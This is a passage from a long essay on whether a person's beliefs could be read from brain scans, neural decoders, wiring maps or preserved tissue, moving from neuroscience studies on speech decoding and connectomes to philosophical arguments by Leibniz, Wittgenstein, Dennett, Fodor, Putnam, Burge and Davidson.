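McIntosh also doubts that researchers are measuring the right thing. Most of these studies average the connections between regions over the whole scan, as if each person had one fixed pattern. But the brain moves between states, and two people with the same average may move between them differently. Longer scans make the average more precise, but it still leaves out these movements. If McIntosh is right, some of what distinguishes a patient person from an irritable one may lie in how their brain activity changes from moment to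 moment.

### Conservatives and the amygdala

Politics provides a good test because other researchers later repeated a striking early study with ten times as many people. In the original study, published in 2011, Ryota Kanai and colleagues scanned 90 students at University College London and asked them to rate themselves on a scale from very liberal to very conservative. The more conservative students tended to have a larger right amygdala, and the more liberal ones tended to have more grey matter in the anterior cingulate cortex. A computer using both regions could tell the very liberal students from the conservative ones about 72% of the time.

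Diamantis Petalas and colleagues published a replication in 2024 with 928 Dutch adults, using an analysis plan they had committed to in advance. They again found a link between conservatism and the size of the amygdala, but it was only about a third as strong as in the original study. They found no link with the anterior cingulate cortex. Marek and colleagues' results would lead one to expect a smaller correlation. The correlation was below 0.1, so someone who guessed a Dutch voter's politics from the size of the amygdala would be right about 52 times in 100.

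The replication makes it more likely that the amygdala finding is real, but doesn't explain it. A larger amygdala might incline people towards conservatism, or certain experiences over a lifetime might affect both amygdala size and politics. Either way, "conservative" covers different opinions in London and Amsterdam, and a person's views on taxes or immigration depend on the political issues around them. Petalas and colleagues used a questionnaire, not brain scans, to determine which of their volunteers were conservative.

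## Do recordings and wiring maps reveal more than dead tissue?

It is hard to tell a person's politics from a brain scan, but researchers have become good at working out which words a person is hearing or trying to say. They record activity in the living brain and translate it with a decoder, a statistical model fitted to recordings from that brain. Other researchers have cut preserved brains into thousands of thin slices and traced the connections between individual nerve cells, which shows far more structural detail than an ordinary autopsy.

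### How researchers build a decoder

Tang, LeBel and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings*, described the best-known decoder that works without surgery. They used functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a rough sign of nerve cell activity, and built a separate decoder for each of three volunteers.

1. The volunteer lay in the scanner and listened to 16 hours of recorded stories. The researchers knew every word and when it came.
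2. They turned the stories into lists of numbers representing the meaning of each phrase. Then they fitted a model that predicts how the volunteer's brain responds to a given meaning.
3. The volunteer heard a new story. A language model proposed many possible wordings, the fitted model predicted the brain's response to each, and the program kept the wordings whose predicted responses best matched the scan.

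The last step is a form of reverse inference, and it roughly follows Bayes' rule:

P(words | activity) ∝ P(activity | words) × P(words)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The first factor on the right comes from the volunteer's recordings. The second, the prior, comes from the language model and is higher for common sentences than for strange ones. The prior makes the output more fluent and usually more accurate, but it could cause errors with delusions. Suppose Edwin thinks "my wife is an impostor", and his brain activity fits that sentence ten times better than "my wife is impatient". If the prior is 500 times higher for the second sentence, the decoder will favour it by 50 to 1.

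Clearer recordings would help with decoding, but fMRI is slow. Freeman (2023) explains in *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans* that the fMRI signal rises and falls over about ten seconds, so more than 20 words can affect a single image. The decoder therefore recovers the gist of a story more often than its exact words.

News reports often quoted an example in which a volunteer heard "I don't have my driver's license yet" and the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The study's supplement prints the decoded text for all three volunteers, and that line appears in only one volunteer's text. At the same moment, another volunteer's decoder produced something about being too ill to get to work. The storyteller mentions cigarettes ten times in the first six and a half minutes, but the word appears in none of the three decoded texts. All three do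 mention college or university at about the right point. When the storyteller meets a crying woman, two of the texts include a woman crying and the third has a girl who looks scared. The matches were much better than chance, though a reader with only the decoded text would struggle to say what the story was about.

The decoders also worked when volunteers weren't listening to speech. According to NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), researchers could tell from the output which of five short stories a volunteer was silently imagining, and the decoders could roughly describe silent films that volunteers watched.

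A decoder fitted to one person failed on another. It also failed to reproduce what volunteers heard when they resisted by naming animals or telling themselves a different story while listening.

Tang and Huth have since eased the first of these limits. UT Austin's *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia* reports that training on a new person now takes only about an hour. The method matches the new person's brain responses to those of people who already have decoders and who heard the same stories or watched the same films. The new person still has to lie in a scanner and pay attention to material the researchers chose.

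Larger collections of recordings help too. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d’Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) combined EEG and magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields, in a dataset of 723 people reading or listening to a total of five million words. Their model could decode words absent from its training set, and it kept improving as they added data.

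### Attempted speech and inner speech

Decoders are much more accurate when surgeons place electrodes in the brain. Most of this work is for people who can't speak clearly because of paralysis. As the person tries to say a sentence, the electrodes record nerve cells firing in the areas that control speech. A computer translates this activity into speech sounds and then, with the help of a language model, into words.

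Researchers measure accuracy by the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words in the correct sentence. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026) lists the 2023 and 2024 results below. All the figures are for a 125,000-word vocabulary, large enough for ordinary conversation.

| Year | What the person did | People | Word error rate |
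|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Tried to speak | 1 | 23.8% |
| 2024 | Tried to speak | 1 | 2.5% |
| 2025 | Imagined speaking | 2 | 26% to 54% |
| 2026 | Tried to speak | 1 | Under 1% |

The 2026 figure comes from *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, by Nicholas Card and colleagues. A man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years. He produced almost two million words, at about 56 words a minute, and kept a full-time job. The researchers measured the error rate by asking him to say words shown on a screen. In everyday use they did not know what he meant to say, so he rated the sentences himself and marked 92% as at least mostly correct.

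Trying to speak is a deliberate act, so these results do not show that anyone can decode private thoughts. Inner speech is closer to private thought. Kunz, Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, studied it in four people with paralysis who had electrodes in the motor cortex, the strip of brain that controls movement. In a first test with seven short words, they correctly identified one woman's word 98% of the time when she tried to say it and 73% of the time when she only imagined saying it. Guessing would have been correct 14% of the time.

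The patterns for inner speech looked like weaker versions of those for attempted speech. A decoder trained only on attempted speech could therefore decode inner speech better than chance. This matters for privacy because a decoder trained on what a person tries to say might also produce some of what she only thinks.

Kunz and colleagues then asked three of the participants to imagine whole sentences. The word error rates were 14%, 24% and 33% with a vocabulary of 50 words, and ranged from 26% to 54% with 125,000 words. The researchers trained the decoder on up to an hour of inner speech, in which participants silently said sentences from a screen, and on earlier recordings of attempted speech.

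Myle, in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words*, reports that in 2026 a Neuralink implant turned a patient's imagined words into audible speech, in the voice the patient had before falling ill. Progress without surgery is slower. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) treats it as settled that inner speech can be decoded, but leaves open whether EEG can do it well enough to be useful. *Inner-Speech Decoding from EEG Across Three Corpora* (2026) notes that nobody has established whether accuracies have been modest so far because of the decoders or the signal.

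### What people think when nobody tells them what to think

Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech that they had not asked for. One woman memorised three arrows and then moved a joystick in those directions. Many people would remember the sequence by silently repeating "up, right, up", and the researchers could decode each of the three directions from a speech area. They could not do this when she had only one arrow to remember or when she had to copy a shape made of lines. She had probably used words for the arrows and a mental picture for the shape.

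In another task, two participants counted coloured shapes on a screen. The decoded numbers tended to rise during each count, as expected if the participants were counting silently. But this analysis relied on knowing beforehand that they were counting, because the researchers had restricted the decoder's vocabulary to numbers. With the full vocabulary, it produced an average of only 0.45 numbers per trial for one participant and 2.0 for the other.

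Finally, Kunz and colleagues asked participants to think about things such as a favourite film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but the sentences were mostly gibberish with an occasional plausible phrase. The researchers chose not to publish the phrases because they could not tell whether these reflected what participants had thought.

Even a much better decoder would be hard to test on free thought. In the cued tasks, the researchers could compare the output with a sentence on a screen, but in free thought they would have only the person's report to compare it with, and people may misremember their thoughts or not think in sentences at all.

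All these decoders depend on information that the recordings don't contain, namely which words accompanied the brain activity. For the fMRI decoder, that information came from 16 hours of known stories that volunteers listened to. For the implants, it came from sentences that participants tried to say or imagined saying when asked, and the man who used his implant at home also judged whether each decoded sentence was correct. Researchers who train probes on language models need known examples too. A small set of examples can be enough, and some can come from other people, but nobody has translated recordings of a person's brain into sentences without any examples of which human brain activity accompanies which words.

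Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of the field, *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, that fluent text may be an exact transcription, a reconstruction of the gist or a choice from a short list. Picking one of five imagined stories is much easier than working out an unknown thought, because a guess will be right one time in five. Yang and colleagues also distinguish producing fluent output from letting a person communicate reliably.

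### From a passing thought to a standing belief

Suppose Edwin had had an implant, and one morning it produced the sentence "That woman is not my wife." We would learn far more from this than his pathologist could learn from his stroke, but we still would not know whether he believed it. He might have been repeating what he had told his doctor the day before, or remembering a line from a play. In the study by Kunz and colleagues, nerve cells in the same areas also responded to words that participants heard or silently read, in patterns similar to those for words they tried to say. The volunteers in the fMRI study heard a storyteller say that she had no driving licence, but they did not come to believe this about themselves.

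Kunz and colleagues found one difference in neural activity that resembles an attitude toward words rather than their content. The overall level of activity differed between attempted and inner speech, even for the same word, and they used this difference to train a decoder to ignore inner speech. But the difference indicates whether a person is trying to speak, and people can try to say things they do not believe. No one has found a comparable signal that separates believing a sentence from merely thinking it.

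A decoder also could not detect Edwin's belief while he was asleep or thinking about clocks, because it translates brain activity and the belief was not active at those times.

Someone who wanted to establish the belief would have to prompt it, perhaps by showing Edwin a photograph of Clara on many different days and checking whether similar thoughts kept returning. If they did, and he also refused to eat with Clara and changed the locks, it would be reasonable to conclude that he believed she was an impostor. His doctor would reach the same conclusion in the same way from what he said aloud. A decoder would have an advantage because Edwin might find it harder to hide his thoughts than to keep quiet, though in 2023 volunteers defeated one by thinking about animals.

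### What wiring maps predict about activity

Standing beliefs must persist in some form when the relevant activity stops, and most neuroscientists think that memories persist in the connections between nerve cells. In the survey described earlier, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues also asked how likely a brain preserved with a good modern method would be to retain enough information for someone to decode at least some long-term memories. The median answer was 41%, but answers clustered around 75% and 10%, so few people may have held a view close to the median. The median was 30% among specialists in memory traces and 50% among the other neuroscientists, but the difference could be due to chance.

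They also did not agree on what a reader should measure. In genetics, each group of three DNA letters stands for a known building block of a protein. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that nobody knows what, if anything, plays that role in memory. It might be the number of receptors at a synapse, the overall strength of the connections between groups of cells, how easily each cell fires, or some combination. In the cold, the tiny spines on some nerve cells in the hippocampus disappear, then return in the same places when the cells warm up, so even the obvious candidates can be missing from a map while the memory survives.

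A wiring map, or connectome, can still reveal a good deal about activity. In 2024 researchers published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 139,000 nerve cells and more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used the map to build a simulation in which every cell fires when its inputs add up to more than the same fixed threshold. They also used estimates of which cells excite others and which inhibit them. When they activated the simulated cells that detect sugar, activity spread to the motor cells that extend the fly's mouthparts. The simulation also predicted which other cells take part in feeding, and experiments on living flies confirmed many of these predictions.

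This is an impressive result to get from structure, but Shiu and colleagues already knew from earlier experiments which cells detect sugar. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues add that feeding is an instinct, not something an individual fly remembers. Flies share their instincts, so researchers can learn about the circuit in one fly and look for it in another, which they can't do with a memory that only one animal has.

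Janne Lappalainen and colleagues studied the fly's visual system, also in 2024. They took the wiring of 64 types of cell from a map, but they did not know how quickly each type responds or how strong each kind of synapse is. They adjusted these values until the simulated network could detect motion. The activity of the simulated cells then agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies, none of which had been used to fit the model. However, the researchers needed to know what the circuit was for, because a network fitted to the wrong task might have produced the wrong activity even with accurate wiring.

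In 2025, Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar created artificial networks with identical wiring but different cell properties, and found that their activity could differ greatly, as in the earlier example of a seizure. They also found that recordings from a small number of cells were often enough to predict the activity of the rest. Someone with a perfect wiring map might therefore need to record only a few cells, but would have to do so while the animal was alive.

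The largest study to combine recordings with a wiring map is the MICrONS project, published in 2025. Researchers recorded about 75,000 nerve cells in a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos. They then sliced and imaged the same tissue, which contained about 200,000 cells and 523 million synapses. Cells that responded to similar features of the videos were more likely to be connected than other cells whose branches passed just as close. Someone who knew what a cell's partners responded to could therefore guess, better than chance, what the cell itself responded to.

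The researchers also built a model from recordings of the cells' activity, and it predicted features of their anatomy and connections, so structure and activity carry information about each other. But these cells respond to edges and movement in a video, which researchers can vary at will and show to a mouse repeatedly. Nobody can present a belief to a mouse this way, and knowing what a visual cell responds to is still far from knowing what the mouse remembers about last week.

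### Has anyone read a memory from preserved tissue?

As of late 2026, no one appears to have read a specific memory from preserved tissue. The Brain Preservation Foundation (2019) described a possible simple success, in which a scientist would examine images of a mouse's preserved brain, down to its synapses and molecules, and work out that the mouse had learned to fear a sound. The Carboncopies Foundation describes a $100,000 prize for the first true demonstration. The prize was still unclaimed in December 2025. *Decoding the Inactive Engram* (Asgarova, 2026), a review that uses the fruit fly as its main example, still treats the question as open.

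Marco Uytiepo and colleagues have come closer than most to reading a memory from brain tissue. In a study discussed in the Carboncopies Foundation's journal club session *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus* (2025), they labelled the cells that were active while mice learned to fear something, then examined those cells with an electron microscope. The cells had formed more contacts in which one terminal connects to several partners at once. Someone who saw many such contacts might suspect that a cell had been involved in learning, but could not tell from them what the mouse had learned. The researchers knew because they had taught it.

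A fair test would be to train 20 mice, half to fear a high tone and half a low one, and give their preserved brains to a researcher who did not know which tone each mouse had learned to fear. She could first study brains from other mice whose training she knew. If she then sorted at least 15 of the 20 correctly, it would be a major discovery, since guessing would do that well only about 2% of the time. But choosing between two known memories is much easier than finding an unknown password in a brain.

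Researchers have made more progress with living people. *Reading specific memories from human neurons before and after sleep* (2026) describes a neural network for decoding specific memories from the activity of human neurons. This is evidence that individual memories have recognisable patterns of activity. An autopsy cannot record these patterns because the activity stops at death.

### Which failures of autopsy would a perfect map correct?

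Some failures of ordinary autopsy come from coarse instruments. Suppose a pathologist examines one slide from each of 14 brain regions, and each slide holds a slice of tissue five square centimetres in area and five thousandths of a millimetre thick. Together the slides contain 35 cubic millimetres of tissue, about 0.003% of a 1.2-litre brain. Even in that tissue, the usual stains do not show how strong the connections between neurons are.

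Complete maps of many brains might therefore reveal a pattern that distinguishes schizophrenia, or explain why some healthy-looking tissue produces seizures. These would be successes at the first two levels, and researchers could label the brains with existing diagnoses. They might also find that people with the same diagnosis have several different disorders, in which case they would need better diagnoses first.

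Even a perfect wiring map would have other limits. A map of J.H., the man with Lewy body dementia whose delusion came and went, might show why he was prone to the delusion but not whether he was having it at a particular moment, unless each episode left its own trace. A map of Robert Card's brain also could not show how many people with the same damage never hurt anyone.

Edwin's belief about Clara is different because he held it for three years and it was probably stored somewhere in the structure of his brain. His pathologist would still need to know how that structure corresponded to his beliefs. Studying other people with the Capgras delusion might provide part of that knowledge, but none of them had spent a lifetime learning to recognise Clara. Researchers can match one living person's brain to another's by showing both people the same film, but they can't do this with Edwin because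 he is dead.

The pathologist might get round this by using the map to build a working simulation of Edwin's brain and asking it who the woman in the kitchen was. The neuroscientists in the survey gave a median probability of 40% that a simulation made from a preserved brain could in theory reproduce an animal's long-term memories, and 62% if researchers had also recorded the animal's brain cells while it was alive. They expected the first simulation of a human brain in about 2125. Even then, the pathologist would learn what Edwin believed from the simulation's answers, much as his doctor had learned it from Edwin's.

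## Are there reasons in principle why content cannot be read from mechanism?

A pathologist with a complete wiring map and a large collection of labelled brains could overcome many of the obstacles described so far. Some philosophers have argued that no amount of equipment would be enough, because a belief is not the kind of thing anyone could find by examining a mechanism. Some of their arguments, if sound, mean that nobody could ever read a belief from a brain, while others show only that an inspector would also need to know about something besides the brain.

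### Leibniz's mill

The oldest of these arguments comes from a short summary of his philosophy that Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz wrote in 1714. In section 17, Leibniz, in *Monadology*, asks the reader to imagine a machine that can think, feel and perceive, and then to imagine it enlarged until a visitor could walk inside, as into a mill. The visitor would see parts pushing one another but "never anything by which to explain a perception". The argument has three premises:

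1. A visitor who examined the whole machine would find only shapes, sizes and motions.
2. Shapes, sizes and motions cannot explain perception.
3. If perception belonged to the machine, its shapes, sizes and motions would explain it.

Leibniz concludes that perception does not belong to a machine. He thought it belonged to simple substances without parts, which he called monads.

The third premise does not appear in section 17. In *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, Lodge traces it to a principle in Leibniz's letters that a body has only those properties whose cause follows from its essence. Most of Leibniz's opponents would have accepted this principle, though John Locke thought God might have added the power of thought to matter.

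The second premise is harder to defend, and the mill gives it no extra support. As Lodge points out, the story only makes vivid what a mechanical explanation has to work with. On one interpretation, Leibniz relied on our inability to conceive how moving parts could produce a perception, though in 1702 he had himself objected that such an inability proves nothing when the difficulty is "only one of imagination". Lodge prefers another interpretation, based on Leibniz's definition of perception three sections earlier as a state that represents many things in a single unity. A machine always has parts, so it is not a unity in his sense, and so it cannot perceive. But a materialist has little reason to accept that only something without parts can represent many things together, since a map has parts and represents a whole city.

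Even if perception has no mechanical explanation, an observer may not need one to read a mind from a body. A sailor can forecast a storm from a falling barometer without knowing why the pressure matters. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz*, Leibniz himself held that God had arranged in advance for mind and body to correspond, so that pain accompanies an injury although the injury does not cause it. So even on Leibniz's view, an observer who knew how the two correspond could read the mind from the body.

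The visitor might also overlook something that is really there. If Edwin had taken her inside one of his clocks, enlarged in the same way, she would have seen wheels pushing one another but nothing that looked like a time of day. She could still have worked out the time from the wheels' positions if she knew how they moved the hands and how people read a dial.

### Wittgenstein's seeds

Ludwig Wittgenstein wrote that he found no supposition more natural than that thinking has no corresponding process in the brain, in which case nobody could read thoughts from brain processes. The remark appears in sections 608 to 610 of *Zettel*, a collection published after his death. Klagge, in *Wittgenstein on Non-Mediative Causality*, dates these sections to the late autumn of 1947, when Wittgenstein dictated them to a typist.

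He compared thoughts to plants. Suppose that a seed always grows into the same kind of plant as the one it came from, but that nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant. A botanist could then predict what would grow only by finding out where the seed came from. Wittgenstein saw no reason why thought should not work in the same way:

1. A plant's ancestry could determine its form without any corresponding structure in the seed.
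2. A person's history could likewise determine what he thinks without any corresponding structure in his brain.
3. If it does, nobody can read his thoughts from his brain.

In section 610 Wittgenstein applied the idea to memory. He imagined recognising a man he had seen years before and remembering the man's name, and asked why anything had to have been stored in his own nervous system in the meantime.

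The first two steps only describe possibilities, so the argument can't show that thoughts are in fact unreadable. Botanists can identify a real seed's species from its DNA. This doesn't refute Wittgenstein, whose seeds were imaginary, but it illustrates that something conceivable can still be false.

The evidence from brains also counts against his supposition. He allowed that the impulses leaving the brain might correspond to a person's words, and doubted only that the order continued "in the direction of the centre". His view is therefore consistent with the implants that decode attempted speech from areas controlling movement. The scanner study in which volunteers watched silent films is harder to reconcile with his view, because they were not trying to say anything. Old memories also survive operations in which the brain's activity stops, which would be surprising if the brain stored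 nothing.

Some of Wittgenstein's followers defend a different claim, that what someone is thinking depends on context. Wenzel (2022), in *Can thoughts be read from the brain?*, quotes Peter Hacker's view that a man can be thinking through a problem while nothing at all is going through his mind. For Hacker, the man counts as thinking because of what happened before and what he can do next. Wenzel accepts that context matters, and that Martians who knew nothing about human life could not read our thoughts from our brains. But he sees no limit to what an observer could read with good enough technology and records of how the person had dealt with the world.

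### What a sentence in the head would have to do

Suppose Wittgenstein was wrong and the brain contains something like writing. In *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, Dennett (1975) asked whether someone who deciphered it would know what the person believed.

His example is Sam, a respected art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know that they are bad and want to help his son, or love may have blinded him to their faults. If he knew they were bad he would always deny it, so his words and actions would be the same either way. It may seem that a scientist could find the answer in Sam's brain, by learning how it encodes the beliefs he doesn't hide and using that code to read what he believes about the paintings.

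Dennett set out six conditions that a genuine code of this kind would have to meet:

1. It has a grammar, so someone who has learned the vocabulary can read sentences she has never seen.
2. Differences between its words and sentences correspond to physical differences in the brain.
3. Those differences are distinct enough for an instrument to detect.
4. The sentences fit the person's obvious beliefs and common knowledge.
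5. Something in the brain reads the sentences and uses them to control behaviour.
6. The sentences are mostly consistent with one another.

The first three conditions concern whether anyone could read the writing, and the others concern whether it records beliefs. An experiment on a locust shows why the fifth matters. Researchers found nerve signals that carried accurate information about the position of the insect's wings, but when they replaced the signals with random ones, the locust flew just as well. The locust apparently did not use the signals, even though the researchers could use them to find out where its wings were.

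To illustrate the sixth condition, Dennett imagined a surgeon who rewires a man named Tom to believe "I have an older brother living in Cleveland". When a friend asks Tom whether he has any siblings, he mentions the brother, and the friend asks for the brother's name. Tom may then realise that he has no brother, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. In neither case has the surgeon given him the belief. To do that, she would have to add many related beliefs, such as the brother's name and memories of growing up with him. The philosopher Joan Straumanis suggested another outcome, in which Tom unconsciously invents the missing beliefs.

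Finding "That woman is not my wife" written in Edwin's brain would therefore not be enough to show that he believed it. His pathologist would also have to show that the inscription had made him suspicious of Clara and led him to change the locks. The pathologist would want to know what he thought had happened to the real Clara, and if he had never wondered, she might doubt that he believed the sentence. Dennett suggests that when someone sincerely asserts sentences that contradict each other, the inscription responsible is less like a belief than like a tumour that makes him agree. Philosophers who doubt that delusions are beliefs would probably say the same about the inscription in Edwin's brain.

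### Too many beliefs, and too few

Storage is also a problem. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand facts to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. Dennett thought this was much too low if every belief needs its own sentence. People have endless trivial beliefs, such as that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant, so the brain would have to store a core of sentences and work out the rest when needed.

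The mechanism that derives the remaining beliefs from the stored sentences also needs information, including what follows from what. If this information were stored as more sentences, a further mechanism would be needed to draw conclusions from them, and so on without end. Dennett concludes that the brain must store some information in a form other than sentences. The argument is sound, but it does not rule out that the brain also stores a large number of sentences.

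Some sentences in the head would not be beliefs. Dennett remembered a line from Chekhov's *Three Sisters*, "Balzac was married in Berditchev", and would have given that answer if offered a thousand dollars to say where Balzac married. But he did not consider it a belief, because he had never checked it and had no settled view. Similarly, an official who found the pledge of allegiance written in a suspect's brain would learn only that the suspect had memorised it.

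Dennett thought that brain writing was more plausible for judgements, the thoughts that pass through a person's mind one at a time, in definite words. But a judgement can misrepresent what the person believes. Even if Sam's last thought was that he had fathered a great artist, he might have been deceiving himself. Dennett then questioned whether there had to be a fact about what Sam believed.

He admitted that he could not prove brain writing was impossible, but he also suggested that the brain might use a code nobody could learn. A row of nine light bulbs, each on or off, can form 512 patterns, enough to represent the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow ordinary binary notation, someone who knows what each bulb adds can read them all. If the numbers were assigned at random, the bulbs would carry just as much information, but there would be no rule to discover. A reader who had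 learned 500 of the patterns would still face 12!, or about 479 million, ways to match the remaining 12 patterns to the remaining 12 numbers. If brains store beliefs like this, Edwin's pathologist could not work out an unfamiliar belief from the ones she already knew how to read.

### Fodor's language of thought

In the same year, the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Language of Thought* that the brain must use a system with a grammar. On his view, believing something means having a sentence with that content in an inner language, often called Mentalese, and having it play the role of a belief. The same sentence in a different role would be a desire or a fear. His case, including arguments that he developed later, goes roughly as follows:

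1. A finite brain can think an unlimited number of different thoughts.
2. Anyone who can think that the nurse suspects the doctor can also think that the doctor suspects the nurse.
3. People can reason from true thoughts to other true thoughts.
4. A system of symbols that the brain combines and rearranges by rules would explain all of this, and no other theory explains it as well.

Fodor concludes that thoughts are probably structured symbols, which somebody could in principle find. This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how good the alternative explanations are. His critics reply that a network of simple units might do the same things without containing separate items that correspond to words.

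Dennett raised another objection, that a person's beliefs might be real without being written anywhere. He had heard the designer of a chess program say that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This usefully described how the rival played, but no such statement appeared in the rival's code. The tendency came from many other features working together.

Fodor answered in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a program's rules may be implicit, but it must explicitly represent the things it applies them to, such as the positions of the chess pieces. This seems a good answer, and it also stops the regress, because the mechanism that draws conclusions can have its rules built in. But it concedes part of Dennett's point. If Edwin's brain worked like this, a scientist might find the thought that Clara was an impostor as a separate item, because he acted on it, but she would have to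 infer his general trust in his own eyes from how the whole system worked.

A scientist who found Mentalese symbols would still have to translate them. Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022) argue in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?* that several English translations might be equally defensible, with no neutral way to choose between them. This is probably a minor difficulty, since translators from German face it too and can still tell English readers what a newspaper reported. A more serious difficulty is that Fodor's theory concerns how symbols behave, not what they are made of, so the same sentence could take a different physical form in each person. Edwin's pathologist would then have no key for matching physical forms to sentences.

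### Identical brains with different beliefs

Wittgenstein also wrote, in a remark Wenzel quotes, that if God had looked into our minds, he would not have been able to see there whom we were speaking of. This could be true even if every thought has its own brain process. Suppose Clara has an identical twin whom Edwin has never met. A picture of Clara in Edwin's mind would resemble her twin equally well, and nothing in the picture would make it a picture of Clara.

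Putnam's *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975) contains the best-known argument of this kind. Putnam imagined a distant planet, Twin Earth, that is almost exactly like Earth. The liquid in its lakes and taps looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, but it has a different chemical composition, abbreviated XYZ. People there call it "water". He also imagined a man named Oscar, living on Earth in 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the chemistry, and an exact double of Oscar on Twin Earth.

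1. Oscar and his double were alike in everything inside them.
2. Oscar's word "water" applied to H₂O, and his double's applied to XYZ.
3. So what is inside a speaker does not determine what his words apply to.

Putnam summed this up by saying that meanings "just ain't in the head". Another of his examples avoids the objection that human bodies are mostly water, so an exact double could not live on a planet without any. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, and he knew the same things about both. His word "elm" still meant elms, because he used it as other English speakers did, some of whom could identify the trees. If people on Twin Earth had swapped the two words, his double would have meant beeches by "elm".

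In *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), Tyler Burge extended Putnam's argument from the meanings of words to beliefs. He described a man who has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, but becomes convinced that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible because arthritis is a disease of the joints, and the man accepts the correction.

Burge then imagined the same man, with the same body and history, in a community where doctors use "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. There, the belief he expresses by saying "I have arthritis in my thigh" could be true. Burge argued that because this man's word does not mean arthritis, he has no beliefs about arthritis. The two men have identical brains but believe different things.

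This conclusion depends on taking the first man's words at face value. One could instead say that he misunderstood the word and believed only that he had some ailment in his thigh that he called "arthritis". But people constantly have beliefs about things they partly misunderstand, and if we reinterpreted all such beliefs this way, few people would have any beliefs about electricity or inflation.

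*Intentionality* (Dennett and Haugeland, 1987) describes American drinks machines that could not distinguish a US quarter from a Panamanian quarter-balboa minted between 1966 and 1984, because the coins had the same weight, size and metal. A machine in the United States makes a mistake if it accepts the Panamanian coin, but the same machine in the same internal state in Panama makes a mistake if it accepts the American one. An engineer could take the machine apart completely without finding out which coin it was supposed to detect. Dennett and Haugeland recognise that the machine gets its purpose from its owners, and philosophers disagree about whether human beliefs get their content in a comparable way.

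If Putnam and Burge are right, beliefs do not supervene on the brain alone. They could still supervene on the physical world as a whole, because the two planets differ physically, and so do the speech and habits of Burge's two communities. Externalism is therefore compatible with materialism, but if it is true, no brain scan or wiring map, however detailed, could show everything a person believes.

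### Does externalism leave anything to read?

One reply is that the brain still determines part of the content. Philosophers call this part narrow content, meaning whatever two exact doubles have in common. Fodor, in *Psychosemantics*, treated it as a rule that takes a thinker's surroundings as its input and gives the full content as its output. For Oscar's thoughts about water:

- on Earth, the rule gives thoughts about H₂O;
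- on Twin Earth, the same rule gives thoughts about XYZ.

Narrow content would be enough for many purposes. Oscar and his double would both walk to the tap when thirsty, and a psychologist could predict this without knowing any chemistry. A psychiatrist could help Edwin if she knew he thought the woman in his house was not the one he had married, even without knowing who either woman was.

Narrow content is hard to put into words. "The clear liquid in lakes" does not quite capture what Oscar and his double share, because the meaning of "lake" may also depend on which planet the speaker lives on. Fodor himself decided in the 1990s that psychology could do without the idea. Still, the two men clearly share something that explains why they behave alike, and not having words for it doesn't stop an inspector from finding it.

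The other reply is that an inspector may also look outside the brain. If content depends on both the brain and its surroundings, someone who studies both could recover it, as Wenzel maintains. For most words this adds little work, because the inspector can safely assume that a human brain's owner did not come from a planet with XYZ. It is harder to find out which people and places someone's thoughts concern, such as Edwin's wife or the government that a patient fears.

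Content may depend on history as well as present surroundings. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined that lightning struck a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, rearranged its molecules into an exact copy of him. The copy, Swampman, would move into Davidson's house and seem to write his articles. But Davidson argued that Swampman could not recognise Davidson's friends or mean anything by his words, because he had never met them or learned a language.

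Many philosophers find this hard to believe. If it is true, a simulation of Edwin's brain might have no beliefs about Clara when it started running, or at least none acquired by knowing her. But the pathologist could still use the simulation as evidence of what Edwin had believed, just as a photograph can be evidence of what someone's face looked like.

### Davidson's missing laws and Lewis's equations

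Davidson's other argument, in *Mental Events*, concerns laws. He thought that three claims were all true, although they appear to conflict:

1. Some mental events cause physical events, and some physical events cause mental ones.
2. Wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the two, meaning a law without exceptions.
3. No strict law connects events described in mental terms with events described in physical terms.

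He reconciled them by concluding that every mental event that interacts with the physical world is also a physical event. Edwin's suspicion caused his hand to turn a key. A strict law covers this, but only when both events are described in physical terms, without reference to suspicion or keys.

The third claim seems to threaten mind reading. Davidson defended it by appealing to how we attribute beliefs. We try to interpret a person as reasonably consistent and sensible, and we revise our view of one belief in light of others. Suppose Edwin says that Clara is an impostor but leaves her in charge of his money. We might decide that he does not really believe it, or that he thinks the impostor is honest. Physicists do not use rationality as a standard when choosing between two measurements of a length. Davidson argued that if mental and physical descriptions are held to such different standards,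 no exceptionless law could connect them.

This would rule out a dictionary that gave the correct belief for every brain state, but an inspector could manage without one. Davidson accepted that there could be useful generalisations with exceptions, and a decoder only needs to be right often enough. Weather forecasters also work without strict laws about cold fronts and storms.

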